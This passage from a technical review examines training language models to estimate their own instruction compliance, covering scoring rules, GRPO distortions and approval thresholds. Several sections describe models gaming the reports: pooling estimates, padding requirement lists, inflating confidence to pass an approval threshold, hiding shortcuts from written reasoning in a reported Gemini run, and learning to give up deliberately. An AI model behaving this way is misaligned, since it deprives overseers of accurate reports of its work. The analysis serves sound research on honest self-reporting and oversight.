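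RLCR would need a bigger change than Rewarding Doubt to serve as confession training. RLCR's reward trains both the answer and the confidence, which would break reward separation. A developer would have to move the confidence into a second output, remove the correctness term from that output's reward, and supply a compliance label for each requirement.

The model may not need to report on itself. The researchers also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to read each question and answer and predict whether the answer was right. On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks after training on HotpotQA, RLCR had the better AUROC, 0.68 against 0.58. A developer who trains compliance estimates should include such a classifier as a comparison, since a self-report that does no better adds little.

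### Scoring every possible report at once

A developer who knows y can compute the score of every possible report, including those the model did not choose. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use this fact to train confidence without sampling any reports. At the point where the model is about to state its confidence, they read the probability qᵢ that it gives to each number i from 0 to 100. The loss is

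Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might state. Ordinary gradient descent then lowers it directly.

The model does not lower its expected loss by randomly varying the number it states. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half has an expected loss of 0.22, while always stating 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always states the available number closest to the true probability.

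The results depended heavily on the model. Training on HotpotQA reduced the ECE on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. The loss function alone therefore does not ensure good calibration.

A developer could apply the same loss to each probability in a confession, using a compliance label for each. This loss trains the model to choose a number given the text before it, but doesn't reward a more useful analysis. Reinforcement learning can do that by sampling and comparing whole confessions. A developer could use reinforcement learning for the analysis and the direct loss for the number, though this combination is untested.

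Another option is to have the model give a verdict and use the probability it assigns to the word "complied" as the estimate. The usual reward, 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, then needs a correction, because if 70% of a group of similar answers comply, it pushes the probability of "complied" toward 1. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) shows that this reward equals half a Brier score plus a term that rewards concentrating probability on any one output, right or wrong.

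The correction is to subtract from each verdict's reward the probability the model gave to that verdict. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that the expected update is then exactly half that of the Brier score. In the example, both verdicts have an average reward of zero when the model says "complied" 70% of the time, so on average training doesn't change that probability. Unlike a number written in a confession, this estimate is visible only to someone who can read the model's token probabilities or sample many verdicts.

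### How the optimizer can spoil a proper score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train reasoning models. As in the example above, it computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. But it then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can remove the incentive for honesty.

In the example, the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.184 if the answer violated the instruction and 0.062 if it complied. Dividing by these numbers makes each violation count for about a third as much as it should, relative to compliance. The table shows the effect when 70% of similar answers comply.

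| Report | Advantage if it complied | Advantage if it did not | Average | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.105 | +0.295 | +0.015 | −0.71 |
| 0.8 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.19 |
| 0.9 | +0.045 | −0.155 | −0.015 | +0.26 |

Before the division, training discourages 0.9. Afterward, it favors 0.9 above the other two.

The effect is easiest to see with two reports per answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The higher report gets the larger reward whenever the answer complied, which is 70% of the time, and how much smaller its reward is the rest of the time no longer matters. Training therefore pushes the report toward 1, just as a reward for correct verdicts would.

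Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the distortion for larger groups. Let σ₁ be the typical spread of the scores when the answer complied and σ₀ the spread when it did not. GRPO then trains the model approximately as if its belief c were

(c/σ₁) / (c/σ₁ + (1 − c)/σ₀).

For the four reports in the example, this turns 0.7 into 0.87.

The distortion also compounds. If the reports lie close to a common value r, then σ₀/σ₁ is about r/(1 − r) for any smooth, strictly proper score. Training therefore pushes the odds of the report toward the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current report. When the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.7 is pushed toward 0.84, and a report of 0.9 toward 0.95. Switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't help, because the same ratio appears in both.

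Bereket and Leskovec tested this first with a minimal model that could state any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it on 10,000 questions in 20 categories, with the log score as the reward. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers. After training with GRPO, the model reported 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. The ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Such extreme reports should produce an ECE of about 0.25, because rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.25 from the nearer end.

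They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. They used real laboratory data, balanced so that about half the outcomes were positive.

| Training method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

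A developer could easily miss this problem. As the accuracy column shows, the reports stay on the correct side of 50%, so a test that only counts correct verdicts would reveal almost nothing wrong. The harm could be severe for compliance estimates, because most answers are more likely than not to comply. The distortion would push their estimates toward the top of the scale, and a reviewer couldn't tell a 60% chance of compliance from a 99% chance.

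The fix is to keep subtracting the average but drop the division. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the analysis to forecasts with more than two outcomes. It proves that subtracting the average of a group of G reports multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which is three quarters for a group of four, and leaves its direction unchanged. The division reweights each outcome according to the spread of its scores. This reweighting doesn't always cause overconfidence. In the formula above, a model that reports 0.2 when the true chance is 0.7 is at first pushed toward only 0.37.

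Ye and colleagues compared the two versions while training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and forecast events. They ran the comparison once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse, while the model picked the most likely outcome about as well as before. The division mainly hurt calibration, and the forecasts were too extreme. Their final system, which left the division out, lowered the model's Brier score on one set of forecasting questions from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Better searching accounted for part of that gain.

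Dividing every score by the same constant is still harmless. The problem is a divisor that depends on the outcome.

RLCR's good results don't contradict this, because its researchers had already removed the division. RLCR may also be less exposed to the problem than confession training. Each response in an RLCR group contains its own answer, so the group can mix right and wrong answers, and the spread of a large mixed group depends little on any one outcome. When several confessions describe one fixed answer, they all share one label, which is the case Bereket and Leskovec analyzed.

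### Too few violations

If a model violates an instruction once in 100 answers, perfect knowledge of every violation would improve its average Brier score by less than 0.01 over a constant report of 0.99, so training gives it little incentive to learn which answers are violations. Many updates may also have no violations to learn from. RLCR used 2,048 responses per update, 32 for each prompt. With 32 confessions for each answer, a confession run of the same size would cover 64 answers per update, and more than half of its updates would contain no violation.

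The developer can collect more violations, but this changes the probabilities that the model learns. If the training data contains equal numbers of violations and compliant answers, the model should learn to report 0.5 for an answer that gives no clue either way, although that answer's chance of complying in ordinary use is 0.99. The calibrated results of the gene experiment have the same limitation because they come from balanced data.

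The developer can correct this by weighting the scores. In the balanced data, each compliant answer gets a weight of 1.98 and each violation 0.02, which restores the ordinary proportions. The average update is then the same as on ordinary data, but every batch contains violations and the update is less erratic. The potential gain per answer remains small. It may be better to train on balanced data first, so the model learns to recognize violations, and then correct the level of its estimates on ordinary data. Both approaches assume that the extra violations resemble those in ordinary use, and violations from planted tasks may not.

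### Reports that stay at a few round numbers

Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to give reports it almost never tries. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three models state their confidence in their answers to mathematics questions. The models mostly gave one of a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

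This pattern remained after training. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration improved but discrimination did not, because the model mostly shifted its reports among the same few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Their description of the training includes GRPO's division, which may have contributed to the overconfidence.

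They attribute the persistence to the update, which pushes the model toward or away from each number in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model should report 0.2 but states that number only once in 1,000 attempts. With 32 reports per answer, there is about a 3% chance that 0.2 appears at all. ConfTuner's loss doesn't depend on which numbers are sampled, but its gradient is also scaled by each number's current probability, so a rare number still gets only a small push.

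Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness. When the developer supplies 0.2 as the correct text, training pushes the model toward it most strongly if the model considers it unlikely. Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target so that training covers the whole scale. The model learns reasoning only from the correct responses, but learns confidence from all of them.

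This extra stage improved all five reinforcement learning methods tested, including RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and three newer ones. RLCR's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. With the extra stage, Rewarding Doubt had the highest AUROC of the five on both mathematics and other tasks. This is encouraging for confessions because Rewarding Doubt is the only one of the five that trains the confidence separately from the answer.

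A similar stage for confessions would sample many answers to each task, label whether each one complied, and build the targets the same way. It would probably help most with low estimates, because a model that usually complies rarely has reason to give them.

The developer must also choose a scale. With the extra stage, Wang and colleagues compared RLCR using words (low, medium or high), whole numbers from 0 to 9, and probabilities in steps of 0.05 or 0.01. AUROC rose as the scale became finer, from 0.80 for words to 0.86 for steps of 0.01. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the whole numbers had the lowest ECE, at 0.167. None of these scales can express a 99.9% chance of compliance. For rare violations, a developer could ask for the chance of a violation instead and allow answers such as "1 in 1,000", but this format would need to be tested separately.

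### Unfamiliar tasks

Every method calibrates confidence much better on the kind of task it trained on than elsewhere.

| Method and model | Training task | ECE there after training | ECE on other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | Trivia | 0.02 | Medicine: 0.45 to 0.11; common sense: 0.28 to 0.29 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.40 to 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.25 |
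| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.04 | 0.23 to 0.13 |
| RLCR with extra fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.09 | 0.47 to 0.18 |

The rows use different test sets, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. The commonsense result is less bad than it looks, because the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The model's confidence became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although it was poorly calibrated.

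Transfer may be harder for compliance. In all of these tasks, the model judges whether a short answer is right, while in a single confession it might have to judge whether it followed a word limit, a privacy policy and a ban on editing files. Training on one of these could teach the model little about the others. A developer should therefore keep whole types of instruction out of training and report calibration on each of them separately.

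One alternative takes its targets from the model's internal activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on these activations to predict whether an answer to a trivia question was right. They replaced the confidence stated in the model's own responses with the probe's estimate, then fine-tuned a base model on the edited responses. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the ECE on other factual datasets from 0.542 to 0.113 without reinforcement learning.

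The probe was much better at recognizing which questions the model could answer than at recognizing which of its answers were right. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65. A model trained on such targets for compliance might learn that it often breaks word limits without learning to tell whether a particular response broke one.

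## Ways to gain from a misleading report

Under a strictly proper score, an honest report is the model's best choice only if the report affects nothing else that the model gains from. That condition fails if the developer judges estimates by calibration alone, lets the model choose which instructions to assess, or uses the estimates to decide what gets approved. In each case, the model can gain from an uninformative or false estimate even though its answer is already fixed.

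### Reporting the average

Pooling means replacing different beliefs with one shared report. Suppose a model is certain that every answer in one half of its output complied (c = 1) and gives each answer in the other half a 60% chance of having complied (c = 0.6). If these beliefs are accurate, 80% of the answers comply. The model could report 0.8 every time, and its long-run calibration error would be zero, just as it would be with honest reports. But a reviewer would no longer know which half contains the violations.

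The Brier score penalizes pooling, which means reporting the average belief for every answer. If a model's belief is 0.6 for half its answers and 1.0 for the other half, a report of 0.8 is always 0.2 away from its belief. Pooling therefore lowers its average score by 0.2², or 0.04, from −0.12 to −0.16. In general, pooling lowers the average score by the variance of the beliefs.

A model trained only on the Brier score therefore has no incentive to pool. It does have one if the developer adds a reward for low ECE, or trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest ECE. On a limited sample, pooling can give a lower ECE than honest reporting. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, with ten at each of the beliefs 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and every belief is accurate. If it reported these beliefs honestly, chance differences between the reported probability and the observed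 frequency in each group would give it an ECE of about 0.10. If it reported 0.5 for all 100 answers, its ECE would be about 0.03, because chance differences partly cancel out in one large group.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all of a model's reports with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes, under the ECE and every other calibration measure known before their work. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) covers forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast, as an agent might when it sees test results during a long task. Over T forecasts, an honest forecaster's distance from calibration can grow like √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it far smaller.

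Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that honest reports minimize. For each cutoff, it splits the answers into those with reports above and below the cutoff, adds up the differences r − y in each group, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of answers, and averages the result over all cutoffs. Because the totals are squared, chance differences contribute the same expected amount however the answers are grouped, so merging groups no longer helps.

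This measure removes the reward for pooling but hardly penalizes it. For T answers drawn at random from the first example, its expected value is 0.12/T for the honest model and 0.16/T for the pooling one. With 100 answers, the difference is 0.0004. Such a small penalty is unavoidable because the pooling model is calibrated, and any sound measure of calibration must approach zero for it as the sample grows. The measure is therefore better suited to testing a model than to training it, and the reward should remain a proper score.

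Some natural extensions again lose the guarantee that honest reporting is optimal. If labels can also say "partly complied", a developer might apply a truthful measure to the model's confidence in the most likely label. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that the resulting measure is not truthful and gives a corrected version. A developer who couldn't decide between proper scoring rules might judge the model by whichever makes it look worst. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that honesty is not optimal under a measure that takes the worst case over all proper rules, even though it is optimal under each one.

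### Choosing what to assess

In OpenAI's format, the model lists the requirements its answer should have met. If the developer averages the Brier score over that list, the model can improve its score by listing easy requirements.

Suppose the only requirement in doubt is that a summary be "short", and the model believes there is a 70% chance that it complied. An honest estimate has an expected score of −0.21. If the model adds three trivial items, such as "the summary is in English", and reports certainty for each, they score 0 and the expected average rises to −0.21/4, or about −0.05. Leaving out the doubtful item would raise the average to 0. Every estimate is still honest, but the reader learns less about the answer.

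Forecasting platforms have the same problem. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters can improve their average score by skipping questions, even when they know the exact probability. A forecaster with an average Brier score of −0.09 should skip any question with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, because the expected score on it is worse than −0.09. Forecasts between 0.3 and 0.7 lower the average whichever way the question resolves, because they are more than 0.3 away from both 0 and 1. A model scored this way on its compliance estimates would gain by skipping the items it is unsure about, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to see.

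Adding up the scores instead of averaging them doesn't solve the problem. Brier scores are never positive, so an empty list gets the highest total. The developer could add 1 to each score so that none is negative. This doesn't change the best probability to report for each item, but every trivial item then earns a full point, so the highest-scoring list is as long as possible.

A better approach is to add up the model's improvements over a reference forecast. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters lose the incentive to skip questions when a platform sums the differences between their scores and the crowd's. For compliance, the reference could come from a separately trained classifier. If the classifier reports b and the model honestly reports c, the model's expected advantage under the Brier score is

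−c(1 − c) − [−c(1 − c) − (b − c)²] = (b − c)².

The average score for listing an item is never negative, so the model gains nothing by hiding one. A trivial item that both the model and the classifier rate as certain adds nothing. If the classifier gives the "short" summary a 90% chance and the model gives it 70%, listing it adds 0.04 on average. The model could still pad the list with items that are easy for it to judge but hard for the classifier, so the developer would need to check for these.

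The simplest remedy is to have the developer or a separate model list the requirements before the confession. The confessing model must then give an estimate for each. A missing estimate can score −0.25, the same as a report of 0.5. An honest estimate never has a lower expected score than that, so the model can't gain by leaving one out. However, whoever writes the list may miss an implicit requirement that the confessing model noticed.

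Alternatively, the model can write the list and receive a separate reward for completeness, which OpenAI's reward model already assesses. If the developer adds up the Brier scores, each honest estimate has an expected penalty of at most 0.25. A reward of more than 0.25 for each genuine requirement listed therefore makes listing it worthwhile, provided the judge recognizes genuine requirements and doesn't reward padding.

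The developer should add this reward to the score, not multiply the two. Suppose the Brier score has been shifted to lie between 0 and 1, and completeness multiplies it by w₁ if the answer complied and by w₀ if it did not. The best report is then

r = w₁c / (w₁c + w₀(1 − c)).

The two weights could easily differ. A judge that finds one violation may look harder, discover other requirements missing from the list, and mark the list as less complete. If the average weight is 1 after compliance and 0.5 after a violation, a model with c = 0.7 does best by reporting 0.82.

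Sempere and Lawsen found a large error of this kind on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that multiplied Brier scores by the share of a question's lifetime for which the forecaster had a forecast in place. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The first two weeks count in full if the event happens, because the question then closes early, but they count for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by opening with a forecast of 74% instead of 10%.

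### When a high estimate wins approval

Developers will want to act on compliance estimates, for example by letting an agent proceed without review when its estimate is high. The model may then have an incentive to report a high number.

Human experts can also gain from a misleading report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, scoring him for accuracy may not stop him from exaggerating the chance of rain.

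*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* applies the idea to AI agents. An agent reports its chance of success, an overseer approves the task if the report is high enough, and the agent's total reward is

w_C × (proper score) + w_A × (probability of approval) × (value of the task).

Here w_C is the weight on calibration and w_A is the weight on approval. For compliance, the chance of success is the chance that the answer complied.

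Suppose the overseer approves reports of at least t, the value of the task is 1, and the model's belief c is below t. Under the Brier score, an honest report has an expected reward of −w_C·c(1 − c) and does not win approval. Reporting exactly t gives

−w_C·c(1 − c) − w_C(t − c)² + w_A.

The model therefore gains from exaggerating whenever

w_A > w_C(t − c)².

With c = 0.7 and t = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.04w_C. Honest reporting is optimal only if the calibration weight is at least 25 times the approval weight. At exactly 25 times, the honest and misleading reports score equally well in expectation.

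A belief closer to the threshold needs a larger weight. At c = 0.85, the ratio must be at least 400. No finite ratio is enough for every belief, because exaggerating a belief just below the threshold carries almost no penalty.

| Calibration weight relative to approval weight | Beliefs that the model gains by reporting as 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | All beliefs below 0.9 |
| 25 | Between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| 100 | Between 0.8 and 0.9 |
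| 10,000 | Between 0.89 and 0.9 |

The choice of score matters most when the threshold is near 1. If the overseer approves only reports of 0.999 or more, honesty at c = 0.99 requires a ratio of about 12,300 under the Brier score but 71 under the log score, which penalizes this exaggeration much more heavily.

A gradual rule spreads the exaggeration across many reports. Suppose the probability of approval equals the report, and the weight ratio is 25. The best report is then c + 0.02, so a model whose belief is 0.7 reports 0.72. This distorts the estimates much less, and a reader who knows the weights can subtract the 0.02. But the overseer now approves about half of the answers that have only an even chance of complying. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that if approval depends smoothly on the report, the total reward is improper unless the probability of approval is constant.

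The overseer could instead raise the threshold to allow for exaggeration. With a ratio of 100, the model exaggerates by up to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.9 approves exactly the answers for which the model's belief is 0.8 or more. The approvals are then correct, but the model reports every belief from 0.8 to 0.9 as 0.9. This works only if the overseer knows the weights and every task has the same value to the model. The raised threshold also can't exceed 1, the highest possible report. With a ratio of 25, approving only beliefs of 0.9 or more would require a threshold of 1.1.

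Pooling can also win approval for answers that would otherwise be reviewed. In the first example, the model had a belief of 0.6 for half of the answers, and a threshold of 0.75 would send that half to a reviewer. If the model reports 0.8 for every answer, the overseer approves them all, including the 20 in 100 that are violations, and a calibration test does not detect the pooling.

The trilemma in the title arises when the most useful action has a chance of success below the threshold. The agent can't take that action, report its chance truthfully and work without permission all at once. It can ask permission, exaggerate the chance, or choose a safer and less useful action. Choosing a safer action changes the agent's conduct as well as its report.

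### Evidence from selecting answers

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* tests the incentive without training a model. It samples up to 32 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. For each task, it picks the response with the highest total of its Brier score and a bonus for confidence above a threshold. It varies the number of responses, the size of the bonus and the threshold, and repeats each combination with five random seeds, for 540 runs.

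Without an approval bonus, choosing the best of 32 responses halved the Brier penalty. With an approval weight four times the calibration weight, the penalty was 41% higher than without the bonus. The selected reports also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected responses had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B gave the same results on all five of the study's tests.

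These results confirm that the bonus favors inflated confidence, but the selection rule nearly guarantees this. They don't show that a model would learn to exaggerate. The experimenters also calculated the confidence from the probabilities of the words in each response instead of using a number the model stated, because in an earlier version 93% of the selected responses stated a confidence of 1.0 and the rest 0.95.

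Whether training would produce the exaggeration depends partly on which probabilities the model reports during training. With a sharp threshold at 0.9, a model whose actual estimate is 0.7 never receives the bonus if it only reports values close to 0.7, so small changes keep leading it back to the honest report. Training can reinforce the exaggeration only once the model has reported 0.9. This offers little protection, because Wang and colleagues found that models mostly state high confidence to begin with.

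### Removing the stake

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* offers two remedies. One is commitment, in which the developer decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone, and the agent hands the rest to a person or a more capable system. This preserves the value of the work only if that person or system is competent. The agent would still gain from exaggerating, so the developer also needs a way to enforce the arrangement.

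The other remedy is to have one component act and a second, called the critic, supply the estimate that decides approval. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, so its reward does not depend on whether the answer is approved. The main weakness of this remedy is that the critic needs as much information about the answer as the component that wrote it. Small errors in the critic's estimates also affect approvals more than the score. Halving the critic's typical error cuts the resulting loss in the Brier score to a quarter, but it only halves the share of answers that the critic wrongly approves.

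Reward separation partly removes the incentive to misreport in confessions, because the confession's reward contains no term for the success of the answer. But the same parameters produce both outputs, so training on the main answer may also make the model favor finishing its tasks when it confesses. Taking the estimate from a separate copy of the model would separate the two more completely.

Boutilier cancels the stake. If approval is worth w_A to the model, the developer subtracts w_A from its score whenever it wins approval, which leaves only the proper score. This requires knowing the stake. If the calibration weight is 1 and the developer underestimates the value of approval by 0.01, the model will still exaggerate beliefs less than 0.1 below the threshold. If the developer overestimates it by the same amount, the model will understate beliefs just above the threshold to avoid approval.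 Boutilier shows that extra curvature in the score near the threshold limits this misreporting. If the stake is a reward the developer added, removing it is easier. If it comes from goals the model acquired elsewhere in training, the developer probably can't measure it well enough to cancel it.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A developer can attach consequences to a report by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

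*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

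In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the other run. The run was small, though, and was not part of training any model that Google released. Written reasoning also differs from a confession, which the developer requests and rewards for accuracy. But both are risky because the model's reward depends on what it discloses. A developer who penalized low compliance estimates might get higher estimates along with more violations.

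### Using the estimates after training

A developer could wait until after deployment to act on the model's compliance estimates. If no reward during training depended on approval, training would give the model no direct reason to exaggerate, and it might keep reporting honestly once deployed. This seems the most practical way to use compliance estimates, but no published study appears to have tested it.

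The greatest risk comes from training on data from deployment. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on conversations in which its work won approval, most of the estimates in them will be high, so the model will learn to give high estimates even though nobody rewarded them on purpose. Leaving the confessions out of this data would avoid the problem. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* suggests that a penalty for moving away from a calibrated version of the model can also limit the drift, as long as that version stays fixed. If each round of training starts from the last one's result, the drift can build up.

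Choosing which version of a model to release creates a similar incentive. A developer who prefers the version that needs the fewest reviews will tend to choose one that exaggerates. Even choosing the version with the best proper score can reward distortion if the test is short. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 competitors. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. In their simulations of a single distorted forecast, the advantage became much smaller after about ten questions, so a long test largely removes it.

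A model might also work out that a low estimate will stop its task. One could test for this by fixing a set of answers and asking for estimates twice, once with a statement that anything below 0.9 goes to a reviewer and once without it. Harmless changes in wording also move estimates, so the test should include several neutral versions of the prompt for comparison.

Honest estimates can become misleading because of how a developer uses them. Suppose a model always complies on half of its tasks and never complies on the other half. Its estimate reaches 0.9 for 60% of the compliant answers and 5% of the violations. About 8% of the answers with estimates that high are violations, which is consistent with an estimate of 0.9. Now suppose the developer has the model try each task up to ten times and approves the first answer whose estimate reaches 0.9. If the attempts are independent, nearly all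 of the tasks in the first half end with an approved answer, but so do 40% of those in the second half. About 29% of the approved answers are then violations, even though the model makes its estimates the same way as before. The developer should therefore measure calibration on the approved answers.

Checking only the answers with low estimates would leave all of these problems undetected, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the approved answers. If a model reports 0.9 for answers that comply only 70% of the time, about 150 checked answers are enough to detect the exaggeration with an error rate below 5% in either direction. Detecting an exaggeration of 0.02 could take about 15,000. A cluster of estimates just above the approval threshold is another warning sign, and the developer can see it without checking any answers.

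## When the model can choose conduct that is easy to predict

So far the model has reported on an answer it could no longer change, and the score could affect only the report. If training also applies the same score to the answer, the model can raise its score by behaving more predictably.

An honest model's expected Brier score, G(c) = −c(1 − c), is highest when the model is certain of the outcome. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting the chef's letter right. If it tries and honestly reports 0.3, its expected score is −0.21. If it ignores the word counts and reports 0, it scores 0, the same as for a letter it is certain to get right. A model that always reports honestly can therefore raise its expected score by violating an instruction on purpose instead of making an attempt that may fail.

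### How large the reward for compliance must be

The obvious remedy is to add a reward of w for complying. An attempt with chance c is then worth

wc − c(1 − c) = c(c + w − 1),

while deliberate failure, honestly reported, is still worth 0. Failure therefore wins whenever c is below 1 − w. With w = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the attempt is worth 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06, so the model does better by failing. If w is at least 1, the attempt is never worth less than failure.

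With w = 0.5, the expected reward is lowest at c = 0.25. A model with a 20% chance of success would therefore lower its expected reward by trying slightly harder. At 40%, trying slightly harder would raise the expected reward, but giving up altogether would raise it more. Whether training leads the model at 40% to try harder or give up may depend on whether it ever tries giving up.

For any smooth proper score, the expected reward rises with c at the rate w + G′(c). Since G is convex, this slope is smallest at c = 0, so w must be at least −G′(0) to keep the reward from falling as c rises. That minimum is 1 for the Brier and spherical scores. For the log score, G′(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), which goes to −∞ as c approaches 0, so no finite w is enough. A larger w only shrinks the range of c in which failure earns the higher expected reward.

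| Reward for compliance (w) | Brier: failure wins below | Log: failure wins below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | c = 0.50 | c = 0.85 |
| 1 | never | c = 0.65 |
| 2 | never | c = 0.31 |
| 5 | never | c = 0.018 |
| 10 | never | c = 0.0001 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves the general condition. The combined reward always favors the answer more likely to be right if and only if

S(r, 0) − S(r, 1) ≤ w for every report r.

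If the left side has an upper limit, some finite w is enough. For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2r, which never exceeds 1, so the method's weight of 1 is the smallest that works. For the log score, the left side has no upper limit.

The limit matters only for low reports, where it caps the penalty for complying after forecasting failure. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to design a hybrid that gives a reward of r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. A model that believes its chance of success is 0.99 but reports 0.999 loses 0.0140 in expected reward, almost the same as under the log score. Yet the expected reward never falls as the chance of success rises. The hybrid therefore suits rare violations in theory, but it did badly in one of their training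 runs, where Qwen2.5-3B reached 23% accuracy on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, compared with 39% when rewarded for correctness alone. They suggest that heavy penalties at high confidence favor low-confidence answers, which are less often right and so leave the model fewer correct answers to learn from.

A developer can also make the log score work by limiting the reports. If no report can be below 1/203, a weight of ln 202, or about 5.3, is enough. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate failure with this version.

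### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with several rewards, including the Brier score at w = 0.5, multiplied by two. One dataset was HotpotQA with two of each question's sources removed at random. The table shows accuracy on this dataset's medium-difficulty questions.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.5% | 43.4% | 38.9% |
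| Brier, w = 1 | 41.8% | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| Brier, w = 0.5 | 23.2% | 32.2% | 21.9% |
| Log, w = 1 | 6.2% | 26.3% | 41.5% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

At w = 0.5, the models gave up selectively, as the algebra implies. Qwen3-4B declined to answer 3% of easy questions and 53% of hard ones, compared with 0.2% and 6% after training on correctness alone. In Qwen2.5-3B's final training batch, all eight responses to one question named a company, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. All eight responses to another question were phrases such as "Unknown" or "Not provided", with a confidence of 0.

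"Unknown" can be a reasonable answer when someone has removed the source. But accuracy on the medium questions fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, so the models were also answering "Unknown" to questions they would have got right.

The incentive didn't always produce the behavior. At w = 0.5, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems. On the hard questions in another set, it stayed at 32%, although giving up on many of them should have raised the model's score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also had mixed results with the log score. In an artificial task, a model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing up to five draws. With the log score, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, while with the Brier score it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log score lowered accuracy only from 62.1%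 to 59.5%, with no sign of deliberate failure.

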